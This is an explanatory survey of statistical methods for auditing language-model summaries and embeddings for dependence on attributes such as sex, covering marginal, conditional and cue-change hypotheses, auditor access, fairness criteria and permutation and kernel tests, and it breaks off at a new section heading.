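# Auditing embeddings and generated text for dependence on protected attributes

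## What an audit for dependence asks

An audit for dependence checks whether what a language model produces varies statistically with a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. The auditor may examine the text the model writes or the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) reports that care services in Britain and the United States already use language models to summarize case notes. A summary that plays down the needs of one sex could affect who receives help.

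Many fairness audits involve no statistical test. According to Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, auditors usually compute a single disparity figure on a set of cases and compare it with a fixed threshold. This figure contains sampling noise, which grows as the groups shrink, so a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. A hypothesis test limits how often chance alone causes a false alarm.

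### Speech, summary and speaker

A parliament might use a language model to summarise its members' speeches. For each speech, the auditor would have the original text (Z), the model's summary (X) and the speaker's sex (A). Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of audit on German parliamentary speeches in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*.

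Statistical tests work on numbers, but X and Z are both texts, so the auditor uses embeddings of them. An embedding is a vector, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long, that a model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. Embedding models place texts with similar meanings near each other, so the distance between two vectors indicates how much the texts differ in meaning. One of the embedders that Simnacher and colleagues used turns each speech into 1,024 numbers. The auditor may take the embeddings from inside the audited model or run the finished summaries through a separate embedder.

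### The vocabulary of testing

A null hypothesis is the statement an auditor tries to reject, here that some kind of dependence is absent. The auditor computes a test statistic, a single number that tends to be large when dependence is present, such as the distance between the average embeddings of women's and men's summaries. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A permutation test, for example, estimates it by shuffling the sex labels many times. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no greater than a level α fixed in advance, usually 0.05.

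A type I error is a report of dependence where there is none. A test is valid at level α if its type I error rate never exceeds α. Writing φ = 1 for a rejection, and P for a distribution of the data that satisfies the null hypothesis, the condition is

sup P(φ = 1) ≤ α,

where the supremum runs over every such P. "Every" matters here. Speeches without any dependence on sex can still be long or short, varied or monotonous, and a valid test has to keep its promise for all of them. Some tests keep it only approximately, as the sample grows.

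Power is the probability that a test detects dependence when it exists. Validity alone is easy to achieve, since a test that never rejects is valid. Suppose that 60% of the summaries of women's speeches mention public spending, compared with 50% for men's speeches. With 100 summaries for each sex, a standard two-sided test of the difference at the 5% level has about 30% power. With 1,000 for each, its power is above 99%.

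### Three null hypotheses

The marginal null hypothesis is that X and A are independent:

X ⫫ A, or P(X | A = female) = P(X | A = male).

It covers the summaries as they stand, whatever the reason for any difference between them.

The conditional null hypothesis is that X and A are independent given Z:

X ⫫ A | Z, or P(X | A, Z) = P(X | Z).

Simnacher and colleagues define a summary as biased if it gives further clues to the speaker's sex once the auditor knows the speech, so they don't have to specify an ideal summary. Z, the information the auditor conditions on, can also be less than the whole speech, such as its topic or the speaker's party. Choosing Z means deciding which differences count as legitimate, and the auditor has to judge this because no test can determine it.

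The cue-change null hypothesis concerns an experiment. The auditor writes two prompts, p and p′, which are identical except that one presents the speaker as a woman and the other as a man. The hypothesis is that the model's outputs follow the same distribution under both:

P(X | prompt p) = P(X | prompt p′).

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give this formulation for any change to a prompt, including a change of sex. They warn against comparing just one output from the original prompt with one from the altered prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ, and an auditor cannot separate the effect of the cue from that randomness using a single pair of outputs. The auditor has to draw many outputs from each prompt and compare the two collections.

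### How the answers come apart

Suppose that women give 60 of their 100 speeches on health and 40 on defence, while men give 30 on health and 70 on defence. The model's summaries give each speech's topic correctly and add nothing else. Then 60% of the women's summaries concern health, against 30% of the men's, so the marginal null hypothesis is false. But every summary of a health speech concerns health, and every summary of a defence speech concerns defence, regardless of the speaker's gender. The conditional and cue-change null hypotheses both hold.

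Real parliaments look like this to some degree. In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to label the topics of about 8 million speeches from 28 European national and regional parliaments. In the speeches from 2017 to 2022, women spoke proportionally more on health, social welfare and education in most countries, and men more on transport, economics and defence. Germany is not in that collection, but content can indicate a speaker's sex in another way in its parliament. Women's share of speeches there rose from 5% in the first legislative period to nearly 40% in the eighteenth, according to *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026). If a summary mentions the politics of the early 1950s, the speaker was therefore very probably a man, and a faithful summariser cannot avoid revealing this.

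*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) shows how badly this can mislead an auditor. In two collections of news articles, 62% and 74% of the gendered words counted were male. Articles with more male words tended to be about sport, and those with more female words about family life. Steen and Markert built summarisers whose behaviour they knew in advance. One picked three sentences at random, so it could not amplify bias. Another was deliberately biased, picking the sentences with the most male words from sport articles and the most female words from family articles. On a score that treats an even split of male and female words as fair, where 0 means no bias, the random summariser got 0.15 on the first collection and the biased one got 0.02. When the articles' own split was the baseline, the random summariser scored 0.02 and the biased one 0.10. But a third summariser, which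 ignored gender and varied only the length of its summaries by topic, scored 0.14, worse than the biased one. Correcting for the overall share of male words is a much weaker adjustment than holding the content of each article fixed.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the prompt includes the speaker's name with the speech, and 40 of 100 speeches by women and 60 of 100 by men criticise the government. The model describes all of these as critical, but when the name is a woman's, it also describes 20 of the 60 uncritical speeches as critical. Both sexes then have 60 critical summaries in 100, so the tone of the summaries is independent of sex even though the model has distorted a fifth of the women's speeches. Ferrara describes the same kind of cancellation in decision-making models, where a bias in favour of a group on one feature offsets a bias against it on another.

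The conditional and cue-change hypotheses can also disagree. Suppose a model writes more gently whenever a speech contains the words "as a mother". Those words are part of Z, so once the auditor conditions on the whole speech, the summary carries no extra information about sex and the conditional null hypothesis holds. But changing the words to "as a father" changes the output. Conversely, a model that receives only the speech may reveal information about the speaker that the speech doesn't contain, and swapping a pronoun need not affect this. Simnacher and colleagues point to memorisation as a possible cause. If the training data included the speech, or others by the same speaker, the model may reproduce phrasing tied to that person.

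| What happens | X ⫫ A | X ⫫ A given the whole speech | Same outputs after a change of cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men speak on different topics; the model adds nothing | False | True | True |
| The model reacts to a cue inside the speech | Usually false | True | False |
| The model reproduces phrasing memorised from the speaker's other texts | Usually false | False | Can be true |
| The model reacts to a name outside the speech, and the distortion offsets a difference in the speeches | Can be true | False | False |

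### What the auditor can have

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect its weights, activations (the values computed inside the network) and gradients. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code and documentation. It could matter a good deal for the speech example, since the training data would show whether the model had been trained on the speeches.

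An auditor with the weights and activations can run any prompt and collect both the text and the model's own embeddings, and so can test all three null hypotheses. The auditor still needs to get labels for the speakers' sex from another source, because even full access to the model doesn't provide them.

Sometimes the auditor has only embeddings, such as a file of vectors from a supplier. With these and the labels, the auditor can test the marginal hypothesis, and also the conditional one if the file includes Z or an embedding of it. Testing the cue-change hypothesis requires the supplier to embed new texts. A rejection here concerns the model's internal representation, and information about sex in a vector may never appear in the text the model writes.

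When an auditor has only text output, the hypotheses they can test depend on whether they can send queries. Without queries, they can test the marginal hypothesis using an archive of old summaries with the speakers' sex, and the conditional one if they also have the speeches. The cue-change hypothesis needs live access, because the auditor must submit altered prompts and sample the answers repeatedly. Rauba and colleagues' method requires only this access and an embedder. But an outside embedder or scoring tool may itself be sensitive to the protected attribute. Rickman tested three sentiment tools on care records that differed only in the sex of the person described. One gave the male and female versions significantly different scores, and Rickman dropped it. Otherwise, the tool's own sensitivity to sex could have been mistaken for a property of the summaries.

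Outside auditors of the most advanced systems often get only black-box access through a programming interface, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this is at the developer's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, partly because auditors can run as many test cases as they want on an AI system, which they can't do with a human recruiter. The broadest tier of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes full access to activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its output probabilities).

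Experiments can partly show how much an auditor of dependence loses without access to a model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had a simulated auditor estimate each one's demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in the rate at which they receive a given decision. Provided the auditor's own estimating model was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to deeper layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. These figures are at best a rough guide for text, since the classifiers took five inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. The pattern also depends on the task. When Goyal and colleagues tested ways to detect lies by large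 language models, access to a single hidden layer helped more than extra queries did.

### From a test result to a conclusion

Rejecting the marginal null hypothesis shows that summaries differ by sex, but concluding that they discriminate requires further premises. The difference may come from what the speakers chose to talk about, or from grammar, since an English summary of a woman's speech will tend to contain "she". Steen and Markert expect some such differences from any summariser and do not count them as harmful in themselves. They replace pronouns and names with neutral markers before comparing summaries.

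Ferrara separates disparate impact, which concerns unequal outcomes, from disparate treatment, in which the decision process itself depends on group membership, directly or through proxies. The marginal hypothesis concerns outcomes and the cue-change hypothesis concerns the process, though swapping "Mr" for "Mrs" leaves most proxies unchanged. Whether anyone is harmed is a separate question. Rickman had two models summarise 617 care records, each in a male and a female version. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences, while summaries from Google's Gemma emphasised men's health problems more and described them more directly. Such differences could plausibly lead to unequal care, but Rickman compared only the summaries and did not examine their effect on decisions about services.

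A small p-value does not mean that a difference is large. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* repeats the American Statistical Association's 2016 point that statistical significance is not the same as practical importance. With tens of thousands of speeches, a test can detect a difference that no reader would notice. Simnacher and colleagues say that a rejection in their audit does not show where in the summaries the extra information lies, measure it on an interpretable scale or identify its cause.

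A failure to reject is even easier to misread. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. A non-significant result may mean that there is no dependence, or that the data were too few or too noisy to reveal it, and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* stresses that the p-value alone cannot distinguish these. The auditor with 100 summaries from each sex would miss the ten-point gap in mentions of public spending about seven times in ten. Some differences could be missed even with more data. Rauba and colleagues compare outputs by the similarity of their embeddings, so a non-rejection in their framework means only that no shift in meaning was detectable by that measure, and the full distributions of text may still differ. For small groups, such as older women from a minor party, Ferrara proposes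 calculating the smallest disparity that a sample of that size could reveal. The thesis calls the range below it a "no-power zone", where the data cannot reject the hypothesis of fairness.

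## Fairness metrics as statements about independence

Research on algorithmic fairness mostly concerns decisions rather than text. Suppose a care service computes an embedding X of each person's case notes, and a classifier uses X to decide whether to offer a home visit. Ŷ is 1 if a visit is offered and 0 if not, Y is 1 if the person needs a visit and 0 if not, and A is the person's sex. Ferrara sets out three common criteria for fairness between groups. Each requires two of Ŷ, Y and A to be independent, either outright or given the third.

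### Three criteria

Demographic parity requires the service to offer visits to women and men at the same rate:

Ŷ ⫫ A, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A = female) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = male).

This is the marginal null hypothesis with the decision in place of the summary.

Equalised odds, also known as separation, requires equal rates among people with the same need:

Equalized odds requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of the protected attribute A given the true outcome Y, written Ŷ ⫫ A | Y. When Ŷ and Y are binary and A is recorded as female or male, this means that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = female, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = male, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

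Women and men who need a visit must be equally likely to get one, and so must women and men who don't need one. This is a conditional null hypothesis in which Z is the true outcome Y. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies the requirement to only one value of Y, usually the one for people in need.

Calibration within groups concerns what a score means. If the classifier gives each person a score R, then 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should need a visit, among women and men alike:

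P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = female) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = male) = r.

The first equality amounts to Y ⫫ A | R, which fairness researchers call sufficiency. Once the score is known, sex gives no further information about need. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition is Y ⫫ A | Ŷ. This sufficiency is unrelated to that of a sufficient embedding, which is an embedding of Z that keeps all the information in Z about X or all the information in Z about A.

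The table shows one decision rule for each criterion. There are 100 women, of whom 60 need a visit, and 100 men, of whom 30 do.

| Criterion met | Group | Offer, need | Offer, no need | No offer, need | No offer, no need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Women | 45 | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Demographic parity | Men | 30 | 15 | 0 | 55 |
| Equalised odds | Women | 48 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Equalised odds | Men | 24 | 14 | 6 | 56 |
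| Calibration | Women | 56 | 24 | 4 | 16 |
| Calibration | Men | 14 | 6 | 16 | 64 |

Under the demographic parity rule, 45 people in each group get an offer. Under the equalised odds rule, 80% of those in need in each group get one (48 of 60 and 24 of 30), as do 20% of those not in need. Under the calibration rule, 70% of those with an offer in each group need it (56 of 80 and 14 of 20), and 20% of those without an offer need one, so scores of 0.7 for the first set of people and 0.2 for the second would be calibrated for both sexes. Each rule violates the other two criteria.

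An auditor can check demographic parity with only the decisions and the group labels. The other criteria also require Y, and *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) points out that correct outcomes are often difficult or impossible to collect. The care service may never learn whether the people it turned down needed a visit.

### What an independent embedding guarantees

Suppose that X ⫫ A and that the service computes every decision from the embedding alone, Ŷ = g(X). Let S be the set of embeddings for which g gives an offer. Then

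P(Ŷ = 1 | A = female) = P(X ∈ S | A = female) = P(X ∈ S | A = male) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = male).

The middle step uses the independence of X and A, and the others follow from the definition of g. Since g can be any function, demographic parity holds for every classifier built on the embedding, even one designed to discriminate. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) aims to provide this kind of protection for data owners who sell representations to buyers they cannot supervise.

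The guarantee doesn't cover equalised odds. Guaranteeing equalised odds requires the embedding to be independent of A among people with the same outcome, X ⫫ A | Y. The converse also fails, because predictions can be independent of A when the embedding is not. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, a model receives three inputs. Only the third depends on the protected attribute, and the outcome depends only on the other two. A regression that gives the third input no weight makes predictions independent of the attribute, although the inputs are not. So if an auditor correctly rejects independence for an embedding, someone could build a classifier on it that violates demographic parity, but the classifier in use may not.

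### The largest possible gap

Exact independence is rare, so it helps to know how much harm a given amount of dependence allows. For two groups, the relevant quantity is the total variation distance between their distributions:

TV = sup |P(X ∈ S | A = female) − P(X ∈ S | A = male)|,

where the supremum runs over every set S of embeddings. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. A yes-or-no classifier amounts to a choice of S, the embeddings it accepts, and its demographic parity gap is the difference in the formula for that S. The largest gap that any classifier can produce therefore equals TV.

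The same distance determines how well anyone can guess A from X. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on women and its accuracy on men, so blind guessing scores 50% however unequal the groups are. (With ordinary accuracy, a classifier could score 95% on the earliest speeches in the German parliament by always answering "man".) If a classifier answers "woman" for the embeddings in S, its balanced accuracy is

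½ [P(X ∈ S | A = female) + 1 − P(X ∈ S | A = male)].

The best choice of S makes the difference between the two probabilities equal to TV, so the best balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) gives the same identity and notes that the best classifier picks the group in which the embedding is more likely.

Suppose the best balanced accuracy is 60%. Then TV = 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The classifier might label 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men as "woman". If the service offered a visit to everyone labeled "woman", 60% of women and 40% of men would get one, a gap of 20 points. An accuracy that looks little better than guessing can therefore allow a serious disparity. Under the American "four-fifths rule" for hiring, a selection rate below 80% of another group's is a warning sign, and here the men's rate is two-thirds of the women's.

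In practice, the auditor knows only the accuracy of the classifiers they have tried. A classifier-based test can show that 60% accuracy is better than chance, but a stronger classifier might reach 70%, which would allow a gap of 40 points. Jovanović and colleagues stress that the best classifier is hard to approximate, and report that earlier methods often made representations look fairer than they were. They avoid the problem by restricting the embedding to a finite number of values, so that they can count the members of each group at every value and put an upper limit on the gap.

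### Why the criteria conflict

In the table, 60% of women and 30% of men need a visit. These shares are called base rates. When they differ between groups, no two of the three criteria can both hold except in special cases. Let b be a group's base rate, t the share of its members in need who get an offer, and f the share of its other members who get one.

Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same t, the share of people in need who get an offer, and the same f, the share of people not in need who get one. If a share b of a group is in need, the group gets offers at the rate f + (t − f)b. When b differs between the groups, this rate also differs unless t = f. Demographic parity requires equal offer rates, so it can then hold together with equalised odds only if the decisions are unrelated to need.

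Demographic parity and sufficiency cannot both hold when the share of people in need differs between groups. If offers are equally common in both groups (demographic parity), and the groups have the same share in need among people with an offer and the same share among people without one (sufficiency), then their overall shares in need must also be equal.

Equalised odds and sufficiency conflict here because the odds that a person with an offer needs it are (t/f) × b/(1 − b), and b differs between women and men. Under the equalised odds rule in the table, t/f is 4 for both groups, so the odds are 6 to 1 for women and about 1.7 to 1 for men. This means 86% of the women with an offer need it, but only 63% of the men. A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria, since everyone with an offer needs it and nobody else does. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*,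 credit the result to Chouldechova, and a version for scores to Kleinberg and colleagues. Ferrara traces both to the controversy over COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

Demographic parity rules out even the perfect classifier when base rates differ, and Zhao and Gordon calculate the price. A group's error rate is at least the difference between the share of its members in need and the share who get an offer. If both groups get offers at rate s, then

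error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ |0.6 − s| + |0.3 − s| ≥ 0.3.

The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. The demographic parity rule in the table reaches this minimum, with 15 errors per 100 people in each group. The same minimum applies to every classifier whose only input is an embedding fully independent of sex. If the total variation distance between the groups' distributions is TV, the same argument gives a minimum of 0.3 − TV, so a distance of 0.2 would lower it to 0.1.

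Making an embedding independent of a protected attribute can remove useful information, because some facts matter to the task and also reveal the group. For example, case notes that mention pregnancy or prostate cancer largely reveal a person's sex, so an embedding independent of sex has to omit or blur these facts even though they affect the care the person needs. Where this is a concern, X ⫫ A | Y may be a better target because it still allows a perfect classifier.

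But the calculation counts every decision that differs from the recorded Y as an error. If the service's records understate women's needs, some of those decisions are correct, and bias accounts for part of the difference in base rates. An auditor can't tell from the decisions and records alone how much of that difference is real.

### Two attributes at once

An embedding or decision can be independent of sex and of race separately but not of the two together. The simplest example uses the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose the service offers a visit if a person is either a woman or Black, but not both, and that there are 100 people in each subgroup:

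| Offers | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Suppose women and men are offered visits at the same rate, and so are Black and white people, but no Black woman is offered one. Separate audits of sex and race would each find perfect demographic parity. If an embedding takes one value for people with offers and another for everyone else, neither attribute can be predicted from it with balanced accuracy above 50%. But the total variation distance between the embedding distributions of Black women and white women is 1, because every white woman gets an offer and no Black woman does.

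*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* that independence from the combination does guarantee independence from each attribute. The auditor can therefore treat sex and race as a single attribute with four values.

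Coarse categories can hide disparities. On the COMPAS data, Lee and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for differences between Caucasians and everyone else. The gap between the two groups shrank, but differences remained between men and women and among the ethnic groups combined in the second category. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making classifiers fair often succeed on single attributes but leave substantial disparities between combinations of them.

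Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 subgroups, many of them tiny or empty. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves that searching a large family of subgroups for a violation of demographic parity is as hard as weak agnostic learning. That is the problem of finding a rule that predicts arbitrary labels slightly better than chance whenever the family contains a good rule. No known method is efficient in the worst case, but standard machine-learning heuristics often work.

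Even if an embedding is independent of a protected attribute, a classifier that combines it with other data about the same person can violate demographic parity. For example, one embedding could record a fair coin flip, and another the exclusive or of that flip and the person's sex. Each is independent of sex, but together they determine it.

### From biased embeddings to biased applications

Much early research on bias in language models assumed that reducing a measured bias in embeddings would reduce bias in the applications built on them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), using the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close male and female words are to words for topics such as careers and family. They made word embeddings more or less stereotyped by altering either the training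 data or the finished vectors. They used each version in systems that detect hate speech or work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and measured the gaps in performance between groups.

Across hundreds of models, no correlation held in general. For pronouns, it was moderate and positive with word2vec embeddings and absent with fastText embeddings. For the share of English hate speech detected, it was positive when the vectors had been moved and negative when the training data had been altered.

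*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) found similar problems in BERT and related models, whose embedding of a word depends on its context. Bias scores from the templates "There is the _" and "The _ is there" were slightly negatively correlated, although the templates contain the same words. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with gender gaps in predicting people's occupations from their biographies, but that comparison covered only five models. Both teams recommended measuring bias in the application itself.

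These findings are compatible with the total variation identity. WEAT compares average similarities for chosen lists of words, so groups can differ in many other ways even when the score is low. Total variation is only an upper bound on the demographic parity gap, so the gap in a particular application may be much smaller, even when total variation is large.

Later studies suggest that the link between bias in embeddings and bias in applications depends on the setting. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, argued that earlier comparisons had often measured one bias in the embeddings and a different one in the application. When they took the word lists from the application's test data, correlations were moderate to high for some measures of application bias and close to zero for others. Mismatched measures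 therefore explain only part of the earlier failures to find a correlation. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, found no correlation across widely used language models and argued that there was no reason to expect one.

There is also evidence on the other side. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) cites Jin and colleagues, who found that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning also helped afterwards, and Orgad and colleagues, who found that another measure of internal representations tracked debiasing better than WEAT did. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier studies and describes weak links when developers fine-tune a model and stronger ones when they adapt it by prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (2025)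 used the same metric for the original model and the prompted task, and found that bias can carry over. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and with them its embeddings, while prompting does not change the weights.

Experiments on retrieval systems provide more direct evidence that an embedder can affect an application. In these systems, an embedder finds a document relevant to a question and a language model uses it to answer. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, fine-tuned an embedder to favour documents about women to varying degrees, then combined 20 versions with each of six language models. For all six models, the answers' bias towards women increased roughly linearly with the embedder's.

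The language models themselves favoured men, so a neutral embedder did not produce neutral answers. Llama 405B, the largest model, gave balanced answers only when the embedder scored 0.32 on a scale from −1 (only men) to 1 (only women). Kim and colleagues scored embedders by the documents they retrieved rather than by the geometry of their vectors, so the experiment provides little evidence about metrics like WEAT.

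A strong association may also have no effect on decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current models with Chilean surnames, using prompts rather than embeddings to measure associations. When the models had to divide 100 probability points among more and less prestigious universities and types of school, seven gave significantly more points to the prestigious options for elite surnames than for common ones. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference was 62 points. The models then scored applicants with identical profiles but different names for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. For five models, including Gemini, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation.

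Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision gap was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link remains possible. The Gemini result is more informative because it shows that a model can associate a surname with high status and still score the applicants almost identically.

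## Distribution-free tests of independence between embeddings and groups

If an embedding is independent of sex, so is every decision computed from it alone. To check for independence, an auditor needs a test that can detect any difference between two distributions of vectors, including differences in spread or shape when the averages are equal. The test also has to be valid without a model of how embeddings are distributed, because nobody has a credible one for vectors of 1,024 numbers. Permutation tests and rank tests are both valid without such a model, but whether they can detect every kind of difference depends on the statistic they use.

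### Shuffling the labels

Suppose the auditor has n summaries, each with an embedding X and the speaker's sex A. A permutation test takes three steps:

1. Compute a statistic T that grows with dependence, such as the distance between the average embeddings of women's and men's summaries.
2. Shuffle the labels at random among the summaries and recompute the statistic. Repeat this B times to get T₁, …, T_B. The embeddings and the numbers of women and men stay the same throughout.
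3. Report p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as T) / (1 + B).

If 11 of 999 shuffled values are at least as large as T, the p-value is 12/1,000 = 0.012.

The test is valid because of exchangeability, the property that reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the summaries are independent draws from one population and X ⫫ A, the embeddings are exchangeable given the labels, as Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*. Given the labels and the set of n embeddings, but not which embedding goes with which label, every matching is equally likely to be the real one under the null hypothesis. A random shuffle also produces every matching with equal probability, so the real matching and the B shuffled ones are B + 1 independent draws from the same distribution.

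Write T₀ for the observed statistic. The p-value is at most α only if no more than α(B + 1) of the values T₀, …, T_B are at least as large as T₀, counting T₀ itself. No more than α(B + 1) of the values can rank that high, and T₀ is as likely as any other to be one of them. So

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α(B + 1)/(B + 1) = α.

The proof holds for any statistic, any number of dimensions and any shape of distribution. Ties between values of the statistic can only lower the error rate below α. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, show that an auditor can restore the rate to exactly α by rejecting at random, with a suitable probability, in borderline cases. The proof does require exchangeability, which fails when several summaries come from the same speaker. The next section covers this problem.

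### A case with eight summaries

Suppose a tool scores the warmth of eight summaries from 0 to 1. The four summaries of women's speeches score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four of men's speeches score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Let T be the women's average minus the men's, which is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that a permutation p-value can never be smaller than 1/n!, because the original order is one of the n! possible orders. For eight summaries that bound is 1/40,320. But reordering the summaries within each sex changes nothing, and there are only 70 ways to label four of the eight as women's, so the p-value can't be below 1/70. The auditor can go through all 70 assignments instead of drawing shuffles at random. The p-value is then the share of assignments with a statistic of at least 0.4. Only the real assignment and the one that gives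 women the four highest scores qualify, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

The count always includes the real assignment, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/70, about 0.014, however different the groups are. An auditor who tests ten attributes and therefore requires p ≤ 0.005 for each can never reject independence with so few texts.

Most statistics for embeddings measure the distance between two groups without regard to direction, so swapping the groups does not change the statistic. When the groups are the same size, this halves the number of distinct values, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) point out in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Here the 70 assignments give 35 distinct values, so the smallest possible p-value rises to 1/35, about 0.029. If the auditor uses the absolute difference in average warmth, four of the 70 assignments give a difference of at least 0.4, so the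 p-value is 4/70, about 0.057. With three texts per group, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so the test cannot reject independence at the 5% level.

### Two shortcuts that break the guarantee

Some software leaves out the added ones and reports the plain share of shuffles that match or exceed the observed statistic. Phipson and Smyth show that the type I error rate is then

(⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1),

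where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. At the 5% level this is 5.9% with 100 shuffles and 9.5% with 20. The excess does most damage when there are many tests. Suppose an auditor tests each of the 1,024 coordinates of an embedding separately, with 1,000 shuffles each. Even without any dependence, the auditor should expect about one p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero.

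Another shortcut is to keep only shuffles that mix the groups well, for instance those that move exactly half of the women's labels to men's summaries. Ramdas and colleagues give a small example of how a hand-picked set of shuffles can fail. It has four observations, two from women and two from men, and T is the sum of the women's values. The auditor compares the original data with two shuffles, each of which swaps both women with both men, so T becomes the men's sum in both. Half the time the women's sum is larger, and then p = 1/3. A test at level 1/3 therefore has a type I error rate of 1/2.

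To avoid this, the permitted shuffles must form a group in the mathematical sense: reversing a permitted shuffle, or applying two in succession, must give a permitted shuffle. Shuffling only among speeches on the same topic satisfies this, and tests that adjust for recorded characteristics rely on it. Ramdas and colleagues also prove that an auditor can use any set of shuffles by drawing one of them at random and combining its reverse with every shuffle in the comparison.

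### Comparing two clouds of vectors

The distance between average embeddings misses any difference that leaves the averages equal. Kernel and distance statistics can detect such differences because they use every pair of texts. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two vectors are. The most common is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2h²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets the distance at which two texts stop counting as similar.

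Let F and F′ be the embeddings of two randomly drawn summaries of women's speeches, and M and M′ those of two summaries of men's speeches. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = E k(F, F′) + E k(M, M′) − 2 E k(F, M).

It compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between the groups. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With n₁ women's summaries f₁, f₂, … and n₀ men's summaries m₁, m₂, …, the unbiased estimate in *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) is

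[Σ k(fᵢ, fⱼ)] / [n₁(n₁ − 1)] + [Σ k(mᵢ, mⱼ)] / [n₀(n₀ − 1)] − 2 [Σ k(fᵢ, mⱼ)] / (n₁n₀),

where the first two sums leave out the similarity of a text to itself.

The MMD is also the largest difference E g(F) − E g(M) over a certain class of functions g. With a Gaussian kernel, these functions are weighted sums of bell-shaped bumps, with a limit on their overall size. Total variation distance has the same form, but it takes the largest difference over every set of embeddings, however irregular, so it is very hard to estimate from a sample. The MMD is easy to estimate because its functions are smooth, but its value does not directly bound the demographic parity gap.

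Energy distance uses distances in place of similarities:

Energy = 2 E‖F − M‖ − E‖F − F′‖ − E‖M − M′‖.

In the example with eight summaries, the average distance between a woman's score and a man's is 0.425. Within each sex it is 0.2, counting each score's zero distance to itself. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.425 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.45. Only the assignments that separate the four highest scores from the four lowest give a larger value, 0.75, so the p-value is again 4/70.

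### Attributes that are not groups

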